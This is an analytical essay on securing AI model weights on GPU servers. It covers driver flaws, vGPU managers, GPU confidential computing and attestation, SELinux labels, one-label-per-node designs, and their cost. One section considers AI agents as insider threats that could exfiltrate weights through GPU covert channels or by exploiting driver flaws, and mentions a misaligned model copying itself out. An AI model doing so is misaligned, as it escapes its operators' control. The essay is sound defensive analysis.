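Malicious guests have had several ways to attack the manager. GCVE (2025), a vulnerability database, lists an August 2025 flaw that let a guest overflow a buffer on the manager's stack and possibly run its own code. In October, Cybersecurity Help's *SB2025101449* (2025) reported an uninitialized pointer in the manager that could also let a guest run code. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24200* (2026) describes a use-after-free from May 2026 that affected the manager on Linux, VMware, XenServer and Microsoft systems.

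Tenable's *NVIDIA Virtual GPU Manager Multiple Vulnerabilities (May 2026)* (2026) also lists CVE-2026-24187, the use-after-free that was the worst of that month's driver flaws, so the manager and the ordinary driver probably share the faulty code.

Another GCVE entry describes a leak that needs no memory corruption. A guest could read measurements of the whole GPU's activity. Because other guests' work affected these measurements, two guests with different labels could use them as a covert channel.

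Nova's developers want to keep the host's part small. Rust for Linux describes a plan in which the host runs only Nova-Core and a driver for virtual GPUs, while the full graphics driver runs in the guests. In July 2026, Krummrich accepted preparatory patches that start the GSP with virtual GPUs enabled. Open Source For You's *NVIDIA Adds vGPU Support to Open-Source Nova Driver* reports on 13 patches from NVIDIA that add the virtual GPU manager.

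Even this smaller host driver would have a lot of power over the guests' data. According to Wang, the manager needs it to provide functions that allocate and map the card's memory, reserve work queues and send commands to the GSP, among others. A mistake in the mapping function could give one guest another's weights. Still, a reviewer would have far less code to read than in a million-line driver, and each virtual GPU would appear to the host as a separate PCIe device that SELinux could label.

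### How GPU confidential computing works

Under ordinary passthrough, whoever controls the host can read the guest's memory. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) points out that the host's VFIO driver can also access the registers and memory of a GPU passed to the guest. A company that rents servers to train a model may not want to trust the cloud provider's administrators with this access.

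GPU confidential computing, which NVIDIA introduced with the Hopper generation, removes this access. On an H100, the process goes roughly like this:

1. The processor encrypts the guest's memory with a key that the host can't read, using Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV. Devices can't access this private memory either.
2. The GPU starts in confidential mode. One of its processors checks NVIDIA's signature on the GSP's first program, and that program checks the main firmware before starting it. The GPU also measures its firmware and settings, meaning that it records cryptographic hashes of them.
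3. A firewall on the card blocks the host from most registers and from a protected region that can take up about 90 percent of GPU memory.
4. The driver in the guest and the GSP agree on a secret through SPDM, a standard protocol for authenticating devices. They derive 44 keys from it: 6 for the GSP, 6 for a security processor called SEC2, and 32 for the engines that copy data.
5. A program in the guest, the verifier, asks the GPU for an attestation report. This is a list of the measurements with a signature from a key tied to the chip.
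6. If the report is correct, the guest marks the GPU as ready and CUDA programs can run. The guest encrypts data and puts it in a staging buffer in ordinary shared memory. The GPU copies the data into its protected region and decrypts it there.

The verifier in step 5 checks a chain of five certificates that leads to NVIDIA. It uses its own copy of NVIDIA's root certificate so that a tampered driver can't supply a false one. It then checks with NVIDIA whether any certificate has been revoked and compares the measurements with reference values NVIDIA publishes. A correct report therefore means that a genuine NVIDIA GPU is running firmware NVIDIA approves of.

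Gu and colleagues tested the firewall by reading all 4.2 million register positions from the host. About 8 percent returned a value other than zero or an error with confidential mode off, compared with only 1,042 positions with it on. NVIDIA has not documented what most of these registers do, so an outsider can't tell whether those 1,042 are harmless.

The GPU doesn't encrypt its own memory, because its designers assumed that opening the package to read the chips would be too difficult. Calculations on the card therefore run at full speed. Moving data to the card is slower, because the CPU has to encrypt it. On early H100 systems, this limited transfers to about 4 GB per second, so loading 140 GB of weights would take 35 seconds instead of two or three. The delay hardly matters if it happens once per run, but it would matter a great deal if the job moved that much data at every step.

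Large training runs also need protection for traffic between GPUs. NVIDIA's original mode, single GPU passthrough, gives each confidential guest one GPU. A later mode, Protected PCIe, allows several per guest, but on Hopper it leaves NVLink traffic unencrypted for speed. Gu and colleagues expected NVIDIA to add NVLink encryption with Blackwell.

Trusted I/O, a set of standards under development, would let an attested GPU access the guest's private memory directly, without the staging buffer. Linux 6.19 added initial support for it in February 2026, but NVIDIA's 590 driver series still used staging buffers on Hopper and Blackwell. Direct access would be faster, but the guest would again depend on the IOMMU to limit which of its pages the GPU can reach.

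### What a hostile host can still see or change

Gu and colleagues traced six paths by which data moves between the guest and an H100 and looked for anything the host could read or alter.

| Path | What they found |
|---|---|
| Commands to the GSP | Contents are encrypted, but queue positions are not. The host could reorder, repeat or drop commands. |
| Memory transfers through the GSP | The time a transfer takes can reveal its size. |
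| GPU fault reports | The host can see when a fault occurs. |
| Managed memory | Part of one command queue is unprotected, but signatures should stop altered commands. |
| Memory clearing | Commands are signed but readable. The host could forge the signal that clearing has finished. |
| CUDA programs and data | Unknown, because the code is closed. |

None of the weaknesses that Gu and colleagues confirmed let the host read model weights. They concluded that the system secures bulk data but not always the context around it. However, the weights travel by the CUDA path, and although the team saw NVIDIA's library fetch encryption keys for that path, they could not follow what it did with them.

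The unencrypted queue positions could be more serious than a leak of context. In confidential mode, the host can write to the memory that holds the buffers GPUBreach exploited. If any of the numbers that the driver fails to check are unencrypted, a hostile host could attack the guest's kernel without flipping any bits on the GPU.

The processor's protection can fail too. Gu and colleagues cite a dozen studies of flaws in SEV and TDX, and fixing many of these flaws requires firmware or microcode updates.

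### What the "driver" measurement covers

An attestation report contains measurements that NVIDIA attributes to the driver, but they don't cover the kernel module. In *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a developer reported that the GPU still passed verification after they compiled and loaded a modified module. A reply explained that the measurements cover the firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU, and that NVIDIA's attestation "does not check the kernel driver directly."

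The processor's attestation, which measures the guest's software, therefore has to cover the module. The operator can extend that measurement to every file on the guest's disk with dm-verity, a Linux feature that checks each block against a known hash. If a correct GPU report were enough to get the key to a company's weights, a guest with a backdoor in its driver could get the key too. That driver negotiates the session keys with the GPU, so the encryption would not stop it from reading the data.

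A correct hash, like a valid signature, doesn't show that the module is free of flaws, and an attacker who exploits a flaw in the loaded module doesn't change the hash of the file on disk. Attestation can likewise prove to a remote owner that the guest started with the right SELinux policy, but not that the policy is still in force an hour later.

### Labels inside a confidential guest

Confidential computing means the guest no longer has to trust the host with its data, but it doesn't reduce what has to be trusted inside the guest. Gu and colleagues count the whole guest as part of the trusted computing base because it has full power to configure the GPU, and they note that compromising the guest also undermines the GPU's protection.

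Confidential computing doesn't protect labels inside the guest from the driver. If the guest runs jobs at s2 and s3, a flaw in nvidia.ko lets the s2 job rewrite its label, just as it would on a server without encryption. The encryption doesn't separate the jobs either. An H100 has eight logical copy engines, and work queues on the same engine share keys, so two jobs with different labels may use the same keys for their transfers.

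The host's labels are still useful, because confidential computing does not stop a Trojan horse in the guest from sending the weights out. The guest can put an encrypted copy of them in a network packet. The host can't read the packet, but it can enforce the write rule by refusing any connection with a lower label than the guest's. An owner who worries about malicious training code still has to trust the host, or some other machine on the network, to enforce that rule.

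### Graviton's untrusted driver

*Graviton* (Volos, Vaswani and Bruno, 2018) proposes changing the GPU so that nobody has to trust the driver with secrets. It assumes an attacker who controls the driver, the operating system and the hypervisor. The application and its CUDA library run in an enclave, a part of a program's memory that the processor protects from the rest of the system.

The driver still decides where in GPU memory to put each buffer, but it can't write page tables. It has to send each change to the command processor, the part of the GPU that receives work from the host. The command processor keeps a record of which application owns each page, in memory that neither the host nor GPU programs can reach. It uses the record to enforce four rules:

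- The driver can't map one application's page into another application's address space.
- It can't remove a page from an application without that application's cryptographic authorization.
- The host can't read or write the page directly.
- The GPU clears the page before another application gets it.

The command processor does the checking that Metzger and colleagues assigned to a trusted component in the kernel. The record takes up only 12 MB for a GPU with 6 GB of memory, and the design leaves the GPU's cores and memory controller unchanged.

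Volos and colleagues could not program a real command processor, so they emulated the new commands on the host, using an NVIDIA Titan Black from 2014. Training a small image classifier took 17 percent longer, assuming that the GPU had hardware to decrypt commands. Without this hardware, training took 53 percent longer. Another small neural network slowed by 33 percent and an option-pricing program by 26 percent. Most of the slowdown came from encryption, so a large model that does more arithmetic for each byte it transfers would probably slow down less.

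Graviton would have prevented a driver flaw from exposing one job's weights to another. It would not have enforced the write rule, because it identifies owners by cryptographic keys rather than labels. A Trojan horse in job A could send A's private key to job B over a covert channel, and B could then use it to access A's pages. The driver would also remain in the host's kernel, where a flaw could still change SELinux's labels for files and for any process outside an enclave.

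### Did anyone build it?

Later designs mostly tried to avoid changing the GPU. *Heterogeneous Isolated Execution for Commodity GPUs* (Jang, Tang and colleagues, 2019) changes the connection between processor and GPU instead. According to Gu and colleagues, this leaves PCIe and GPU memory open to physical attacks. *Building GPU TEEs using CPU Secure Enclaves with GEVisor* (Wu, Tian and Kim) uses processor enclaves without new hardware, and criticizes earlier designs that rely on the GPU driver.

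Mai, Zhao and colleagues (2023) argue that hardware changes take too long to reach production. Their system, Honeycomb, analyzes the code of GPU programs when they load to ensure that they access only their own memory. *Telekine*, by Hunt, Jia and colleagues, shows that isolated GPU programs can still leak information through side channels, which Graviton did not address, and tries to close that gap.

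NVIDIA's H100 was the first commercial GPU with confidential computing. Like Graviton, it has a protected memory region, a secret key built into the chip and encrypted commands. But the driver in the guest still writes the page tables, and encryption hides the commands only from the host. No GPU on sale appears to use Graviton's ownership checks.

Customers may not have asked for ownership checks. A company that rents a whole GPU and runs only its own jobs on it worries about the cloud provider, and NVIDIA's design addresses that worry. The checks would mainly benefit the few operators who want to run jobs with different labels under one driver.

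| Design | Where the driver runs | Who must trust it | What the labels separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GPU node | Host kernel | Every job on the machine | Files and processes, until someone exploits the driver |
| GPU passthrough | Guest kernel | Jobs in that guest | Whole guests, each with its own GPUs |
| Virtual GPUs | Guest kernel, with a manager on the host | Jobs in that guest; all guests must trust the manager | Guests that share a GPU, if the manager and firmware work correctly |
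| GPU confidential computing | Guest kernel | Jobs in that guest | Whole guests, as with passthrough; the host can't read their data |
| Graviton (emulated only) | Host kernel | Nobody, for data in enclaves and protected GPU memory | Files and processes, until someone exploits the driver; keys separate GPU data |

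## Against whom do labels on a GPU host still work?

Labels on a shared GPU host work well against people who make mistakes and against most programs that keep to their permissions. They are much weaker against anyone who can run CUDA code and knows of a flaw in the driver, and they can't stop a hostile administrator or vendor.

To compare these cases, suppose a server stores a weights file labeled (3, {weights}) and its GPUs run jobs at both level 3 and level 2, all in the category {weights}. The administrator has exempted the GPUs' device nodes from the level rules so that both kinds of job can run. In each case, somebody wants a copy of the weights in a directory at level 2.

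### A careless employee

A researcher with clearance for level 3 copies a checkpoint to a home directory to test it, forgetting that the directory is at level 2. The copying program has to run at level 3 to read the file, so SELinux blocks the write, without involving the GPU driver.

Ordinary file permissions would have allowed the copy, because the researcher may read the file and write to the directory. Labels also cover copies nobody thought about, since a training job at level 3 gives that level to its checkpoints, logs and temporary files. But if someone mislabeled the weights file, SELinux will enforce the wrong label.

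A cluster can prevent many such accidents without sensitivity labels. *HPC with Enhanced User Separation* (Prout, Reuther and colleagues, 2024) describes how MIT Lincoln Laboratory does this on its shared research computers. A kernel patch stops users from opening their files to everyone, and users can share files only through project groups whose membership a data steward approves. The team reports far fewer opportunities for accidental leaks, though it gives no counts. Groups have no write-down rule, however, so a member of two projects can still copy a file from one to the other, which a label would stop.

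### A program or AI agent that keeps to its permissions

An AI agent at level 2 that tries every route open to it but doesn't exploit flaws can't copy the weights. SELinux keeps it from opening the file, and the GPU driver keeps it out of the memory of level 3 jobs.

An agent at level 3 is harder to confine. Suppose it manages training runs and is allowed to read the weights. SELinux stops it from saving them at level 2, but the agent could pass them to a cooperating program at level 2 through a shared GPU buffer or the timing of the GPU's caches. The label therefore stops an agent acting alone, but may not stop two programs working together on one GPU.

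An operator can close these GPU routes for an agent that only edits code or reads logs by denying it GPU access. An agent that does machine learning research needs the GPU because its work includes writing and running CUDA programs. That access gives it the same technical opportunities as a human insider, and the label may fail if the agent finds and exploits a driver flaw.

The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), from a nonprofit group that works with AI companies, already counts a misaligned model that tries to copy itself out as a distinct form of insider threat.

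### An insider who may run CUDA code

The label on the weights file prevents a researcher at level 2 from opening and copying it, but a driver flaw like the ones Quarkslab found would let the researcher bypass the label.

On a fully patched node, the researcher needs a flaw that NVIDIA hasn't fixed. Few researchers could find one alone, but an insider may be working for a criminal group or a government that supplies the exploit. Insiders also know which driver version the cluster runs and have a good excuse for running unusual GPU programs. If an exploit crashes the driver, the crash may look like an ordinary bug.

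MIT Lincoln Laboratory avoids part of this problem by never running two users' jobs on the same compute node at the same time, so an insider who takes over a node's kernel finds no other user's job running there. Users can log in only to nodes where they have a job running, and a script clears the GPU after each job.

### An administrator who can load modules

An administrator who can load kernel modules can use one to change labels directly, without exploiting a flaw in the driver. SELinux can deny module loading to most administrators, and the kernel can require modules to be signed, but labels still won't stop someone who controls both the SELinux policy and the signing key.

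An operator can divide these powers so that one administrator runs the machines, another signs the modules, and neither can change the policy alone. Thiergart and colleagues recommend that two people approve any critical operation on protected weights or their encryption keys. They suggest enforcing this with cryptography, for example by splitting a key so that nobody holds all of it. On a labeled node, the two-person rule would also have to cover boot settings, because an administrator who can start a different kernel doesn't need to load a module.

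Having fewer administrators also helps. Prout and colleagues wrote tools that let support staff see other users' processes or publish shared datasets without becoming full administrators.

### A compromised vendor

A malicious GPU driver in the host's kernel can read the weights and send them out through the network card, bypassing SELinux's checks. Nothing on the host can reliably stop it. A network switch could still block the transfer by refusing traffic from the node to any machine at a lower security level.

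The switch should preferably come from a company other than NVIDIA. NVIDIA also sells network cards and switches for training clusters, so an attacker inside the company might be able to compromise both the GPU driver and the switch. Thiergart and colleagues apply this reasoning to links between buildings, which must pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers.

Their defense for the GPU itself is weaker. Their draft has accelerators accept only firmware that the manufacturer has signed, which doesn't help if the attacker can use the manufacturer's key. They also rely on testing and inspecting the hardware and on protecting the chip from tampering during design and manufacturing.

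### What official evaluations cover

To have a product certified under the Common Criteria, a vendor writes a security target, which lists what the evaluators will check and what they may assume. Labels have gradually disappeared from the security targets for Red Hat Enterprise Linux, so its certificate may not help a buyer answer these questions.

Oracle's configuration guide for the labeled mode of its Linux is based on a similar guide for Red Hat's system, with copyright dates up to 2007. At that time, an evaluated configuration could include labels. In the security target for version 7.1, Red Hat (2016) allowed administrators to use the multilevel policy but made no security claims for it. The evaluators checked only that SELinux could not weaken the protections Red Hat did claim. Red Hat (2025) excluded SELinux, virtualization and containers from the evaluation of version 9.4.

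Both evaluations assume that administrators are neither careless nor hostile. The 2016 target also assumes that users cooperate "in a benign environment". The 2025 target assumes that users aren't hostile but considers malicious software that runs in a user's name. Neither hardware list includes a GPU.

An operator who loads NVIDIA's kernel module can hardly claim to be running the evaluated configuration. The 2016 target requires a particular set of packages and forbids deviations from Red Hat's configuration guide. It allows unevaluated applications that run as unprivileged tools. The CUDA library might qualify, but the kernel module it needs runs with full privileges. In version 9.4, the kernel checks drivers and modules against built-in keys, but passing this check doesn't make a module part of the evaluation.

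DISA, the US Defense Department's information technology agency, publishes the military's settings for Red Hat's operating system in the *Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9 Security Technical Implementation Guide* (2024). According to ComplianceAsCode's *DISA STIG for Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9*, a set of automated checks for the guide's settings, they also apply to Red Hat's edition for computing clusters.

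The same project's rules for the previous version, which appear in ATO Pathways' *Guide to the Secure Configuration of Red Hat Enterprise Linux 8*, require the kernel to reject modules that are unsigned or signed with an unknown key. They still allow third-party modules, so a site can comply by signing NVIDIA's module itself and adding its own key to those the kernel accepts.

Standards written for AI are more likely to mention the GPU. ETSI, a European standards body, lists isolation of accelerator resources as a core security service of an AI computing platform, according to Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms*.

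### One label per node

An operator can stop relying on the host's labels by giving each node only one label at a time. Other machines then keep the labels apart:

- The scheduler, which assigns jobs to nodes, sends each job to a node with the same label.
- The storage servers send a node only files that its label may read, and accept writes only at its own level.
- The network switches refuse connections that would carry data to a lower level.

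None of these machines needs a GPU driver. The level 2 researcher's job now runs on a server that doesn't hold the weights. A driver flaw could give the researcher full control of that server, but the storage servers won't send it the weights.

*Minimizing Trust with Exclusively-Used Physically-Isolated Hardware* (Yao, Seyed Talebi and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes "strong" from "weak" trust, which explains why giving each node a single label helps. A component needs strong trust if it has to withstand hostile inputs. It needs only weak trust if one program has exclusive use of it and it is reset before and after, because it then only has to work correctly with normal inputs. The paper's system is designed for smartphones, but the idea also fits GPU servers. On a node with mixed labels, the driver needs strong trust because it has to keep the jobs apart. Weak trust is enough on a node with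 one label, provided that the reset clears everything and the driver has no backdoor.

The storage servers and switches must identify the node, not the user. If a storage server accepts whatever user name or label a node sends, an attacker who controls the node's kernel can send a false one. The server should instead base access on the physical port the node is plugged into, or on a key that belongs to that node.

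MIT Lincoln Laboratory's cluster doesn't fully meet this condition. When a program connects to another node, the receiving node's firewall queries the sending node to find out which user owns the connection, and a compromised kernel could return a false answer. Some InfiniBand connections also bypass the firewall. These gaps matter less for the laboratory's main purpose of containing accidents and badly behaved programs.

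| Who wants the copy | Mixed labels on a GPU node | One label per node |
|---|---|---|
| Careless employee | SELinux stops the copy | Storage servers stop the copy |
| Program that keeps to its permissions | SELinux stops the copy, unless a cooperating program shares the GPU | Storage servers and switches stop the copy |
| Insider who may run CUDA code | Succeeds with a driver flaw | Also needs a flaw in the scheduler, storage or network |
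| Administrator who can load modules | Succeeds | Fails if other people run the scheduler, storage and network |
| Compromised GPU vendor | Succeeds | Can read the weights, but switches may keep them from leaving |

### What does it cost in idle GPUs?

Restricting each server to one label leaves some GPUs idle. For example, jobs with four different labels might need 3, 5, 13 and 22 GPUs on a cluster of eight-GPU servers. If labels can share servers, the jobs need 43 GPUs in total and fit on six servers. If they can't, a label that needs d GPUs takes ⌈d/8⌉ servers, so the four labels take 1 + 1 + 2 + 3 = 7. At $2 per GPU-hour, the extra server costs $16 an hour, or about $140,000 a year.

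This kind of waste depends on the number of labels, not the size of the cluster. Each label can leave at most seven GPUs idle, so a company with four labels and 10,000 GPUs would have at most 28 idle, or less than 0.3 percent. Giving each user whole servers can waste far more. If 1,000 users each ran one job on one GPU, they would occupy 1,000 servers and leave 7,000 GPUs idle.

Prout and colleagues limit the waste by letting jobs from the same user share a node. They rejected the stricter option of reserving each node for a single job because it uses the cluster poorly when a user runs many small jobs.

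Uneven demand can cost more than rounding up. Suppose two labels each need up to 40 servers at times, but never more than 50 between them. The operator needs 80 servers if each one keeps its label permanently, but only 50 if servers can change labels. The 30 extra servers would cost about $4.2 million a year at the same price. An operator therefore has a strong reason to move servers between labels, but must first clear the GPU's memory, the local disks and anything an attacker may have left in firmware each time.

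### Security Level 5 and trusted code

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, RAND, 2024) defines five security levels for AI systems. A system at the highest, Security Level 5, should have a plausible chance of withstanding top-priority operations by the most capable states. Nevo's later *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach that level.

Thiergart and colleagues turn this goal into requirements meant to be achievable for AI companies by 2028 or 2029. They acknowledge contributions from senior security staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, who may not endorse the whole draft.

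Under the draft, the weights stay in "Weight Enclaves", isolated networks each within a single facility. Only software that the organization has tested and signed may run there. Researchers can't write and run code interactively inside an enclave, and AI models' experiments run elsewhere. This keeps the insider with a CUDA program away from the weights, so the host's labels don't have to confine that person.

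NVIDIA's driver would still have to run in the enclave. Testing and signing programs won't remove all the driver's flaws, but it makes them harder to exploit, because an attacker has to go through a program that the organization has approved. But researchers who study a model's internals need direct access to its weights and often write exploratory code, and they would have to get each new program tested and signed.

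The draft also proposes protecting the weights from the host. Data would reach the accelerator encrypted, and the accelerator would block the host from its memory before decrypting anything. Not even an administrator could override this block. The host's kernel would then have no control over who can read the weights, so a flaw in it would matter much less.

Current hardware doesn't offer all of this. Thiergart and colleagues point out that memory isolation on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs depends on a protected environment on the CPU, so the GPU doesn't control it alone. A compromised host might also leak data by combining permitted operations. The draft suggests having firmware check the order of operations, or running only larger GPU programs that reviewers have checked as a whole.

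As a last defense, special hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave. With an illustrative limit of 10 kilobytes per second, a terabyte of weights would take more than three years to leave, no matter who controlled the host. The same limit would allow about 2,500 tokens (short pieces of text) per second, at four bytes each. That might be enough for a small research team, but probably not for thousands of AI agents. The approach works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs people need.

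A speed limit can't protect anything as short as an encryption key. This matters because the draft has staff carry weights between enclaves on encrypted disks, which a thief might steal. Thiergart and colleagues also admit that the limit may prevent training one model across several sites.

### The case for keeping labels on the host

SELinux is useful even on a node with one label. A storage server can control read access only for the whole node, but SELinux can control it for each program, so it can let the training job open the weights and keep out a monitoring tool or a web notebook.

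A strict SELinux policy also makes an attack harder. Without SELinux, an intruder who takes over a monitoring tool running as root can copy the weights file. With a strict policy, the intruder also needs access to the GPU or another weak part of the kernel, and an exploit that works there. Failed attempts to open the file appear in the log, and a clumsy exploit may crash the driver, so the operator has a better chance of noticing.

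How long this advantage lasts depends partly on AI. Nevo expects AI models to make attackers with few resources more capable. If a model can find and exploit driver flaws, an intruder won't need much skill of their own.

Labels also take work to maintain. Prout and colleagues argue that mandatory access control has remained niche because it doesn't scale to thousands of users and project groups. They mention a labeled storage system from Seagate that is no longer on sale. This objection is weaker for a company that mainly wants to protect its weights, because it may need only a few labels.

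A greater risk is that an operator trusts the labels too much and fills idle GPUs on level 3 servers with level 2 jobs. In the four-label example, this would save one server, or about $140,000 a year, but anyone who could run a CUDA job on those servers would need only one driver flaw to reach the weights.
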